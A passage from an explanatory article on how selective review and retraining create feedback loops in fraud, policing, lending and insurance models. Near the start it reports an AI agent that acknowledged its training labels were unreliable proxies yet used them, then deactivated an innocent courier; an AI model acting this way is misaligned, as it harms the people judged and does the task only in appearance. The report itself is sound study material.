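| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

When the engine deactivated a courier, it was right 98% of the time. But it caught only 44% of the thieves, and more than half of the couriers it left alone were stealing.

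The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used this history as its training labels. It counted a courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated him or the company's staff had confirmed a theft, and it counted the rest as honest. It built several statistical models and reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases held back from training. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen courier labelled a thief higher than a randomly chosen one labelled honest, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The agent then had to judge 308 couriers whom the engine had first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. It acted against one of them, who was not among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

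The AUC was high because the agent had learned to predict whom the company would catch. The 308 couriers were, by construction, people the engine had not caught, so a model that imitated the engine was of little use. The agent noted that the labels were proxies and not independent proof of intent, but it used them anyway.

The agent's instructions were partly to blame, because they recommended the engine's history as a guide to what thieves and unlucky couriers look like. With shorter instructions that left out this advice, the same agent compared delivery records with the destination buildings and caught 40 of the 78 thieves without deactivating an innocent courier. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average score was 8.8 out of 100 with the longer instructions and 32.0 with the shorter ones. Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in three places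 and that they ran each combination only once per version. They think the comparison shows how wording steers a model, but not that models choose poor labels unprompted or that statistical classifiers are worse than rules.

### Past decisions without retraining

A past verdict can affect new decisions even if nobody retrains the model. Some organisations use a language model to decide refund requests or claims, and give it similar past cases to consult alongside the written policy. As soon as a mistaken decision enters the database of past cases, it can influence the decision on the next similar request.

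Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how strongly recorded decisions influence a model's verdicts. They wrote requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, such as Airbnb's and Best Buy's, and kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others when it saw no past cases. They then showed the model three past cases that were near-copies of the request and changed only the recorded decisions. Switching these from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

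One customer requested a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. The customer had played for three hours before the update, an hour over the limit for an automatic refund. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the three past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the recorded decisions removed, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, possibly because a borderline request looks weaker next to strong ones. The effect was similar in size whether human judges thought the request should be approved or denied, so it was not simply a correction towards the right answer. Even accurate records changed DeepSeek's approval rate, which was 55.1% without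 past cases, 44.1% with approvable cases correctly marked "approve" and 28.7% with deniable cases correctly marked "deny".

These figures come from close calls and near-copies, where past decisions are likely to matter most. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of switching the decisions fell to 9.0 points, and the margin of error extended down to zero. The researchers tested single decisions and did not feed the results back into the store, so it is unknown whether a mistake would spread or die out over a long series of requests.

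They tested a safeguard in which a second model decides each past case afresh from its facts and replaces the stored decision before anyone uses it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were deliberately reversed, the safeguard reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%. This was short of the planned 70%, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no reduction. An additional analysis that measured only movement in the direction of the reversed decisions suggested that re-checking removed most of that movement. But the checking model also makes mistakes, and these enter the record in place of the old ones.

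### What reviewer accuracy leaves unknown

A manager with an experienced team would be partly right to think that most of this doesn't apply. The Allegheny call workers resisted many wrong scores, experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system, and a fraud investigator who reaches the cardholder by phone doesn't need to trust the score. A bank can also stop storing rejections as fraud.

But good reviewers can only correct the labels of the cases they see. Suppose that investigators at the imaginary bank are right 95% of the time, on both frauds and genuine payments. Of the 100 payments they review each day, they recognise 38 of the 40 frauds and clear 57 of the 60 genuine ones, leaving five wrong labels. Meanwhile, the 30 frauds that the model didn't flag and cardholders didn't dispute are recorded as "genuine". A team that never made a mistake would still leave those 30 wrong labels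 in the data, or 160 if there were no disputes, as in a tax office. The courier platform had the same problem. Its risk engine was almost always right about the couriers it deactivated, but it missed most of the thieves.

A bank can measure the accuracy of reviewers' verdicts by comparing them with later disputes. If it compares them only with a colleague's verdicts, it will count mistakes that both reviewers made as correct. Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of customers, especially if the bank checks some groups more than others.

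A reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases also doesn't carry over to the rest. Among flagged payments, 40% are fraudulent, so if a reviewer wrongly marks 5% of genuine payments as fraud, 38 out of 41 of her fraud verdicts are still correct. Among all payments, only 0.2% are fraudulent. If she checked 500 random payments, she would expect to find one real fraud and to mark about 25 genuine payments as fraud. An error rate that hardly matters in the alert queue would make almost all her fraud verdicts on unflagged payments wrong, unless she confirmed each one with the cardholder.

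## How retraining turns selection into a feedback loop

Retraining a model on reviewer verdicts creates a feedback loop. The model's scores determine which payments investigators review, and the resulting verdicts shape the next model, whose scores determine the next round of reviews. Gaps and mistakes in the verdicts can therefore grow with each round. If a bank trained a model once on last year's verdicts and never changed it, those gaps and mistakes would still limit the model, but they would not grow.

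In a feedback loop, an error in one model influences where people look, so the new data can seem to confirm the error. Collecting more data through the same loop doesn't help. Much of the research on this concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Patrolling a neighbourhood is like reviewing a payment, because the police discover some crimes only where they patrol.

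### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because they could estimate it from a health survey, independently of police records. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics, and estimated that the rate of drug use varied little across the city. In police records for 2010, however, drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

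Lum and Isaac then fed the city's drug crime records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software at the time. The algorithm is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each square on a map of the city has a background crime rate, and every crime recorded there temporarily raises the square's predicted rate. The squares with the highest predicted rates become the next day's targets for extra patrols. Over 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were about the same for both groups.

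In this first result, the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records, without a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols uncover extra crime. They increased the number of crimes observed in targeted squares by 20% and included the additions in the data for later predictions. Compared with the run without additions, the algorithm predicted an increasingly large share of crime in the squares it was already targeting.

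The 20% is an assumption, and it almost directly determines the direction of the result. The survey estimates are also open to question, since people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum defends them as a reasonable proxy in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page of replies to critics from HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She also points out that the loop does not depend on them. Even if the police began with perfectly representative records, extra patrols in some squares would make later records unrepresentative.

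### An urn with two neighbourhoods

The Oakland simulation shows a feedback loop getting worse over a year, but not its long-run outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out that outcome with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Suppose one officer covers two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside. An urn contains one ball for each crime on record, marked with the neighbourhood where the crime happened. Every day the police department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the neighbourhood on the ball, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball for that neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood therefore gets patrols in proportion to its recorded crime. In the simplest version, the department learns of crimes only when the officer discovers them.

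Let *z* be Northside's share of the balls, *a* the chance that a visit to Northside uncovers a crime, and *b* the same chance for Southside. On any day, the department adds a Northside ball with probability *z* × *a* and a Southside ball with probability (1 − *z*) × *b*. When it adds a ball, the probability that the ball is for Northside is therefore

*z* × *a* / (*z* × *a* + (1 − *z*) × *b*)

If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, *a* and *b* cancel out and this probability is *z*. New records then have the same split as the old ones on average, whatever that split is, so the records have no tendency to move towards the correct value of 50%.

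Northside's share eventually settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a *beta distribution*, a standard probability distribution for proportions, whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each neighbourhood, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 for Northside and 40 for Southside, Northside will usually end up with between 55% and 65% of the patrols, even though crime is the same in both. If the department instead tossed a coin each day to choose the neighbourhood, it would find equal amounts of crime in each.

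Now suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in Northside and 11% of the time in Southside. Northside should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, 47.6% of the first new records come from Northside. But the patrols follow the records, and once Northside gets only 47.6% of the patrols, it produces only 45.2% of the new records, which pulls its share down further. Southside's slightly higher crime rate counts twice, because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds there.

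Whenever *a* is smaller than *b*, the formula gives a value below *z*, unless *z* is already 0 or 1. Northside's share therefore keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that with probability 1 all patrols eventually go to Southside, even though the two areas' crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

This drift can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls for each neighbourhood and the officer makes one visit a day, a rough calculation suggests that Northside's share would take more than 350 years to fall to 40%. An organisation that made 1,000 checks a day would reach that share in about four and a half months. The drift is also faster if the system discards old records, because they slow changes in the share.

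Ensign and colleagues applied the urn to the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. They started with 609 balls for one area and 379 for the other, matching the numbers in the police records, and modeled forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They took the true rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, from Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. At those rates, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Its share started at 61.6% and converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

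### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can report a burglary whether or not an officer was nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn. Let *q* be the weight that the department gives to reported crimes and 1 − *q* the weight it gives to crimes its officers discover. Northside's share stops changing when the split of new records matches the split of patrols. If reports and discoveries both match the true crime rates, this happens when

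*z* = [*D* + *R* − √((*D* + *R*)² − 4 × *D* × *q* × *a*)] / (2 × *D*)

where *D* = (1 − *q*) × (*b* − *a*) and *R* = *q* × (*a* + *b*). This is the solution when Southside has more crime. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and a weight of 5% on reports, *D* is 0.0095, *R* is 0.0105 and *z* is about 0.29. Other weights give the following results:

| Weight of residents' reports | Northside's long-run share of patrols |
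|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 47.6% (the correct share) |

Even a small weight on reports keeps patrols from abandoning Northside, because reports still come in when no officer is there. A weight of one half removes nearly all of the error in this example. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas, the same formula with equal weights gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

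These results depend on residents of both neighbourhoods reporting crime equally reliably. If people in Northside reported half as often for the same amount of crime, its share would settle at about 30%, even with equal weight on reports and discoveries. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and by type of crime. In fraud detection, outside signals such as cardholders' disputes serve the same purpose as crime reports, and they too help only to the extent that people notice and report fraud.

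### Filtering what officers discover

Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix that changes only the data the prediction software receives. The department leaves out some of the crimes that officers discover, and leaves out more of them in places that officers visit more often.

Suppose officers make 900 visits to Northside and 100 to Southside, and 10% of visits in each place uncover a crime. The records show 90 crimes in Northside and 10 in Southside. If the department keeps each Northside record with probability 10% and each Southside record with probability 90%, it keeps about nine from each place, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

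In the urn, the department keeps a discovered crime with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. It then adds a Northside ball with probability *z* × *a* × (1 − *z*) and a Southside ball with probability (1 − *z*) × *b* × *z*. The ratio of these probabilities is *a* to *b* for any *z*, so the urn ends up with the correct split. Crimes that residents report don't need this filter, because they don't depend on patrols. When the department uses both sources, it must count reports in full for the neighbourhood the officer did not visit, or the split will still be wrong.

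The filtered urn converged on the correct 56.7% for the two Oakland areas. Ensign and colleagues then tried the same filter on PredPol's algorithm. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the share of patrols varied wildly from one run to another and didn't settle at the correct value. With the filter, it still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

The filter works because the department knows how likely it was to visit each place, which it may not know if officers choose their own routes. The filter also can't recover crimes in a neighbourhood that no officer visits, and it has to discard most of the records from the places where the police spend most of their time. Weighting each record by 1 divided by its selection probability, so that records from heavily patrolled places count for less, would make the same correction without discarding any.

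### A lender whose customers would all repay

The loop affects where police officers look for crime and which loan applicants get a chance to repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay but the lender still refuses 90% of them.

Suppose the lender records only whether an applicant owns a home or rents. Homeowners make up 10% of applicants and tenants 90%. A single adjustable number in the model sets the estimated chance of repayment for both groups, and the two estimates always add up to 100%. The model can never rate tenants above homeowners. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%.

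Suppose the first model estimates a 51% chance of repayment for homeowners and 49% for tenants. The lender accepts the homeowners and refuses the tenants. All the homeowners repay, so retraining on the accepted applicants raises the estimate for homeowners as far as the model allows, perhaps to 99%. The estimate for tenants falls to 1%, although no tenant has received a loan. Further retraining won't change these estimates, because the homeowners keep repaying.

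If the lender could see whether every applicant would have repaid, retraining would have the opposite effect. The 90% of applicants who rent would outweigh the 10% who own, and training would raise the tenants' estimate to its maximum of 50%. The lender would then accept everyone.

The example proves that retraining on accepted applicants can produce the largest error the model allows, but not that real credit models behave this way. The model in the example can't represent the truth, which is that everyone repays, and any repayment by homeowners raises the predicted risk for tenants. If the model had a separate estimate for each group, the homeowners' repayments would leave the tenants' estimate at 49%. The lender would still refuse tenants and learn nothing about them, but their predicted risk of default would not rise. Real models fall between these two cases, because most use some of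 the same parameters to score different kinds of applicant.

### When retraining settles down

The example matters because earlier theory was reassuring about retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change the population they describe. A lender's model can do this if applicants learn what it rewards and change their finances or application forms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call retraining the tried and true response to shifting data of all kinds. The question is whether retraining can ever keep up when each new model shifts the data again.

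If it does, the result is a *performatively stable* model, one that is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The training error must also have a smooth bowl shape with one lowest point. γ measures how sharply the bowl curves, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects its slope. Retraining therefore converges if the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model.

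Under this condition, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ε × β / γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. If the population reacts too sharply, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which every model makes its own prediction wrong, so retraining alternates between the same two models forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its conditions fails.

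The theorem also assumes that the organisation sees the outcome of every case. Valdrighi and colleagues drop that assumption but keep everything else as favourable as possible. In their lending example, applicants don't react to the model, so ε is zero and the condition holds. A single round of retraining would reach the stable model if the lender saw every outcome, but it leads to the opposite end of the range when the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants.

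In the example, retraining still settles, but on the wrong model. So a bank whose model changes less with each version can't conclude that the model is right. Even with complete data, a stable model may not be the best one, because another model might perform better on the data that it would itself produce.

The lender's fixed threshold also makes the available data change abruptly. Lowering the tenants' estimate from 50% to 49% hardly changes the model, but it removes 90% of applicants from the next training set. The convergence theorem requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data.

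Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a less contrived lender, with credit scores based on FICO data. The lender received 100,000 applications in each of 400 rounds, and its decisions slightly changed applicants' scores. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a final model further from the stable model than did a method they propose, which allows for the worst case among refused applicants. A method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost no better than retraining on the latest acceptances. A lender therefore can't count on old acceptances to make up for missing data on refused applicants, since most of them came from the same side of the threshold.

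### How far the simple models carry over

The urn model used by Ensign and colleagues may not carry over to fraud review at a bank. They concede that it has only two areas and ignores much of the information that a richer system might use. They expect the feedback problem to persist with more areas but did not prove it.

The urn also leaves out checks that find nothing, and this omission matters more for a flagging model. The department records the crimes that officers discover but not their fruitless visits. Reviewers record their fruitless checks as "genuine" verdicts, which can correct an imbalance.

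Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns from builders and 1,000 from restaurants, and 10% of each are false. It audits 300 builders and 200 restaurants and finds 30 and 20 false returns, respectively. If the office trains its model only on the audited returns, the model correctly estimates a 10% rate for both trades. But if it labels every unaudited return "honest" by default, the rates appear to be 3% for builders and 2% for restaurants. If the office then divides next year's 500 audits in proportion to these rates, builders will get 300 again and restaurants 200. As in an urn model, the previous allocation determines the next one, even though both trades have the same rate of false returns.

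A strict ranking would be even worse than the urn. If the office gave all 500 audits to the trade with the higher estimated rate, restaurants would get none the following year. But the urn keeps sending some patrols to Northside for a long time, because it chooses places in proportion to their records.

More realistic simulations give mixed support to the urn's prediction. In tests by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol's own algorithm produced erratic patrols rather than a steady rise to 100%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares three systems in simulations of Baltimore. Racial disparities grew in most scenarios with all three, except where the crime data changed enough to move police attention to different neighbourhoods. Even then, a longer run might have shown disparities growing in the new direction. The systems also responded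 differently to feedback, so a result for one may not apply to another.

The closest comparison for a flagging model is an experiment by Pombal and colleagues, who simulated the feedback loop using real bank account applications. Wrongful rejections of older applicants multiplied as each new model learned from its predecessors.

### Evidence from police departments

There is much less evidence from systems in use. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial of PredPol's method in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Every day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which.

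The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any loop would therefore direct police towards places where residents ask for help. This reasonably answers the version of the urn model that relies only on discoveries, but it is less reassuring if residents of some areas report crime less often, or if more officers on the street lead to more reports.

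Arrests in the algorithm's areas were about double those in the analysts' areas, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. The number of arrests per crime was no higher, and in one division it was lower, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested.

Isaac (2018) disputed this in *Human in the Loop*, reporting a significant increase in arrests of Black residents in the targeted areas after adjusting for the population of each ethnic group. But the adjustment divides a group's arrests on both kinds of day by the same population, so it can't change the percentage increase, which was 122% for Black residents of the Southwest division. The significant result seems to come from applying a test designed for numbers of arrests to rates per 100,000 people. Isaac's objection to using all arrests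 as the measure is stronger, because between 35% and 41% of arrests in the police data for the three divisions were for minor matters such as loitering or drug possession, which the algorithm was not trying to predict.

Neither analysis tests for a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so any change that patrols on the algorithm's days made to the crime records would also have been in the records on the analysts' days. Detecting a loop would require comparing places that used the software for a long time with similar places that didn't, or tracking how predictions, patrols and recorded crime affected one another.

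The Markup (2021), a news organisation, came closer to following a system over time. Its reporters analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions, most of them from 2018 to 2021, for 38 American cities and counties. The software made the most predictions for neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents, and this pattern matched existing disparities in arrests. That is consistent with a feedback loop, but training the model once on data that already contained the disparities would produce the same result.

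Only 11 police departments supplied the arrest data needed to check whether predictions changed arrest rates. In those places, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. This compares the same areas on different days, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared areas chosen by the algorithm with areas chosen by analysts. The doubling in Los Angeles may therefore have happened because the algorithm chose places with more crime, rather than because its predictions changed what officers did there.

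If officers mostly ignored the predictions, the software had little influence on the next day's records, and the loop was weak or absent. The Markup asked police departments how officers had responded, but nearly all of them refused to provide the data. Only one supplied more than a few days of records, and these were so sparse that the reporters doubted their accuracy. By contrast, when a bank sends its investigators a fixed number of alerts every day, its model determines which payments they open, and the bank can look up every one.

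## Why missed cases can stay missed

If a flagging model gives one kind of fraud such a low score that nobody checks it, retraining may never correct the mistake. Such a blind spot can last indefinitely if four things are true:

1. Reviewers record verdicts only on the cases they check.
2. The model alone chooses which cases they check, and it picks those with the highest scores.
3. No outside signal reveals the truth about the other cases.
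4. What the model learns from the checked cases does not carry over to the kind of case it misses.

If all four premises hold, no evidence about the missed kind of case ever enters the training data. The model keeps scoring these cases low, so reviewers keep ignoring them. However, each premise can fail in practice.

### Two groups of insurance claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and can review 500. Its model groups the claims by their recorded features and estimates the share of fraud in each group, so every claim in a group gets the same score. Suppose also that the reviewers never make mistakes.

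| Group | Claims per month | Truly fraudulent | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 20% |
| B | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 2% |
| All others | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 1% |

Group A has the highest estimate, so all 500 reviews go there. They uncover about 100 of the month's 580 frauds. Precision is 20%, as the model predicted, so the insurer has no reason to doubt the model. The same 500 reviews in group B would have uncovered 150 frauds. Next month the insurer reviews group A again, because it has learned nothing new about group B.

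The size of the error makes no difference here. If the model estimated 19% for group B, group A would still get every review.

The number of reviews matters more. With 1,050 reviews, the insurer would check all of group A and then 50 claims from group B, which has the next highest estimate. The model would predict one fraud among those 50, and reviewers would find about 15. But if the estimate for group B were 0.5%, the insurer would have to check 9,000 other claims before reaching any in group B.

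### Why too much suspicion corrects itself

The model could also make the opposite error, estimating that 30% of group B's claims are fraudulent when the true rate is 2%. The insurer would then spend its 500 reviews on group B and find about 10 frauds, instead of the 100 it would have found in group A. After retraining, the estimate for group B would fall to about 2% and the reviews would return to group A, so the insurer would miss about 90 additional frauds only once. Underestimating group B makes it miss 50 a month, so the total passes 90 by the end of the second month and keeps growing.

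Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. They offered it as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. A manager who gets one bad delivery from a new supplier may never order from it again, and so never find out whether that delivery was bad luck.

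*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains even if people only try an option less often, rather than avoid it completely, because they think it is worse. An underestimate then gets corrected, but more slowly than an overestimate. In the insurance example, even ten reviews a month in group B would find about three frauds a month, while the model predicts one every five months. An error that large would soon be obvious, but a smaller one could go unnoticed for much longer.

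Lending and automatic blocking have the opposite asymmetry, because refusals produce no label. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that a lender may not observe its own losses. Excessive suspicion therefore persists in systems that refuse cases, unlike the insufficient suspicion that persists when a team reviews them.

### What default labels add

So far, the estimate for group B has stayed at 2% because there are no new data. The estimate gets worse if the insurer labels every unreviewed claim "genuine".

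Suppose each group's estimate is the share of its past claims recorded as fraud, and each estimate is initially based on 1,000 claims. Group B starts with 20 recorded frauds, or 2%. A month later, another 1,000 claims have been added, all labelled "genuine", and the estimate is 20 in 2,000, or 1%. After a year it is 20 in 13,000, or 0.15%. The wrong estimate also looks more and more certain, because it is based on a growing number of records. If the insurer discards old records, the estimate eventually reaches zero.

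Default labels also distort the estimate for group A, because the insurer reviews only half of that group's claims. After a year, the estimate has fallen from 20% to about 11%. Group A still ranks first, so the insurer keeps allocating its reviews the same way.

Treating a missing label as a clean record can be very misleading. In 2025 fraudsters used stolen cards to load money onto accounts at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) tested a detection method on the company's records of the attack. On one day the method flagged 466 users, of whom 81 were on a police list of confirmed fraudsters. If all the others were honest, its precision was only 17%.

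But the police list had stopped growing partway through the attack. He and Loh, who both work at Grab, picked 20 of the other 385 users at random and checked on them about 15 months later. Grab had deactivated all 20. They estimate from this that precision was at least 87%. Many of the bans came from later fraud cases, so they don't prove that every user was already cheating on the day in question. Even so, a model trained on the police list with everyone else marked "genuine" would have learned from many false labels.

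### Outside signals by field

Outside signals can reveal a blind spot without any review. They are most dependable when someone loses money or suffers harm, notices it, and has a reason to tell the organisation. Fields differ greatly in this respect:

| Field | Evidence of bad cases the system let through | Evidence of good cases it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Borrowers default | Almost none, though a refused applicant may repay another lender |
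| Card payments | Cardholders dispute charges they notice | Some customers complain when a payment fails |
| Content moderation | Users report posts | Users appeal against removals |
| Insurance claims | Occasional tip-offs | Claimants contest refusals |
| Money laundering | Very little, apart from police enquiries | Customers complain about frozen accounts |

A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it will almost certainly notice, although that may take months or years. Card disputes arrive sooner but are a less complete record of missed cases.

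In content moderation, user reports can reveal missed posts and appeals can reveal wrong removals, but both are selective. Someone who receives a threat from a stranger may well report it, but a threatening post in a closed group whose members all approve of it may go unreported. Users also report posts that they merely dislike, so a report needs checking before it can serve as a label. Appeals come only from people who know about the removal and think it worth contesting, so a small number of appeals doesn't show that the removals were right. If a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author, there will be no appeal.

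Almost nothing outside a bank's own checks reveals money laundering, because both parties to a transfer may want to keep it secret and the bank loses nothing by carrying it out. A bank that reports a suspicious customer to the authorities often never learns whether it was right. In that case, even reviewed accounts have no confirmed outcome, and the reviewers' suspicion has to serve as the label.

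An outside signal may also be too weak to shift the reviews. Suppose tip-offs reveal the same share of unreviewed frauds in every group, and the insurer labels all other unreviewed claims "genuine". If that share is half, groups A and B will both appear to have a fraud rate of 15%. If it is smaller, group A will still appear to have the higher rate and will continue to get every review. In the urn model of policing, by contrast, even a small weight on residents' reports kept patrols from abandoning a neighbourhood, because the police divided their visits in proportion to the records.

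The insurer could learn more from the same tip-offs by counting them separately for each group. Suppose only 5% of unreviewed frauds come to light. Each month the insurer would then get about 15 tip-offs on the 1,000 unreviewed claims in group B (1.5%), five on the 500 in group A (1%) and four on the 8,000 others (0.05%). These rates are far below the true fraud rates, but they rank the groups correctly and show that group B deserves attention. The comparison fails if outsiders notice fraud much more easily in one group than in the others.

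### Recovering late and unreported fraud labels

Card disputes are plentiful enough that researchers can try to reconstruct the missing labels from them. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, treats a fraud label as something that has to survive several stages before anyone can train on it. Dhama, who works at Mastercard, illustrates this with an imaginary month in which 10,000 of a network's 1 million payments are fraudulent:

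| Stage | Frauds lost | Frauds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The card issuer declines the payment, so nobody learns its true outcome | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report arrives after the model has been trained | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The label is wrong | about 200 | about 2,300 |

The apparent fraud rate is then about 0.24%, roughly a quarter of the true rate. The remaining frauds are also unrepresentative, because they come disproportionately from diligent issuers and tend to be easier to recognise.

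Dhama's method estimates three probabilities for each payment: that the issuer approves it, that someone reports its outcome, and that the report arrives in time. If these are 70%, 90% and 95%, the chance of getting a label is the product, about 60%. Let *q* stand for this product and *f* for a model's estimate of the probability of fraud. In the simplest version, a payment without a label gets the value *f*, and a payment with a label gets

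*f* + (label − *f*) / *q*

where the label is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. Dividing by *q* gives more weight to labels that were unlikely to arrive, so that they also represent similar payments whose labels are missing. The average of these values over all payments is the corrected fraud rate, and a new model can train on the individual values. Dhama adds a further adjustment for wrong labels.

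The fuller version handles each stage separately. Dhama proves that, with enough data, this version gives the right fraud rate if, at every stage, either the estimated probability of passing that stage or the matching estimate of fraud is correct. The rate of wrong labels must also be known or well estimated.

The proof assumes that labels are missing at random, which fits poorly with how disputes work. Cardholders report fraud but rarely contact the bank to confirm that a payment was genuine, so a report is itself strong evidence of fraud. Dhama considers milder violations, such as issuers reporting severe frauds more often, but a system that produces few labels for genuine payments departs much further from the assumption. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the method on real payments.

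The method also needs overlap. If an issuer declines every payment to a certain category of merchant, *q* is zero for those payments, and Dhama acknowledges that any estimate of their fraud rate is an extrapolation. Group B at the insurer has the same problem if it gets no reviews or tip-offs.

Waiting for more reports can also be impractical. In Dhama's illustration of an ordinary card network, half the labels arrive within about 23 days, and a bank that uses them without correction should wait about 77 days before training. For instant payments, which have no equivalent of the card dispute system, he assumes that only 20% of frauds are reported and that half the labels take more than 139 days. The recommended wait is almost a year, by which time the fraudsters have moved on. These figures are assumed, but they explain why he thinks instant payments also need methods that don't depend on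 fraud labels.

### Whether lessons carry over

Reviewing one kind of case can sometimes improve a model's estimates for another. Suppose group A is windscreen claims, group B is bumper claims, and newly opened garages submit many of the false invoices in both. Reviews in group A show that new garages are risky. If the model uses the garage's age in the same way for every claim, its risk estimates for bumper claims from new garages will rise too, and some may become high enough for review.

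If the two groups have nothing relevant in common, reviews of one provide no information about the other. Reviews of one group can also shift predictions for the other in the wrong direction, as at the lender where homeowners' repayments raised the predicted risk for tenants.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a model can stay wrong forever when what it learns from some cases doesn't apply to others. In their example, a lender starts with correct outcomes for a random sample of applicants, then retrains only on those it accepts. One applicant in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the rest, and accepting members of this group is slightly worthwhile.

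In the simplest version of their model, suppose the initial sample includes 100 people from this group. The average benefit of lending to the group is 0.1 units above the lender's cut-off, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 results then has a standard error of 0.1, so it has a 16% chance of falling below the cut-off by chance. If it does, the lender refuses everyone in the group from then on, and its losses grow with every applicant it turns away.

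This result shows that a blind spot can begin with representative data. But it guarantees only small errors, because the group has to be close to the cut-off, and even closer if the initial sample is larger. Bad luck of this kind is very unlikely to explain the error in group B, because if the insurer had begun with 100 random reviews there, the chance of finding two frauds or fewer would have been less than one in a billion. More plausibly, the claims in group B were mostly honest when the insurer first trained its model, and fraud increased later.

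Other evidence suggests that what a model learns from selected cases can carry over well to other cases. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's study of email spam, in which retraining on the selected messages worked better than a method that also reversed some of the filter's decisions at random. Perhaps different kinds of spam share enough words for a filter to learn about one from another, though the random reversals also had a drawback.

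### An experiment with auditors' findings

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested whether feedback from reviewers helps a model find new kinds of problem. Journal entries are the individual records in a company's accounts. Auditors have to check them for errors and manipulation but can examine only a small fraction.

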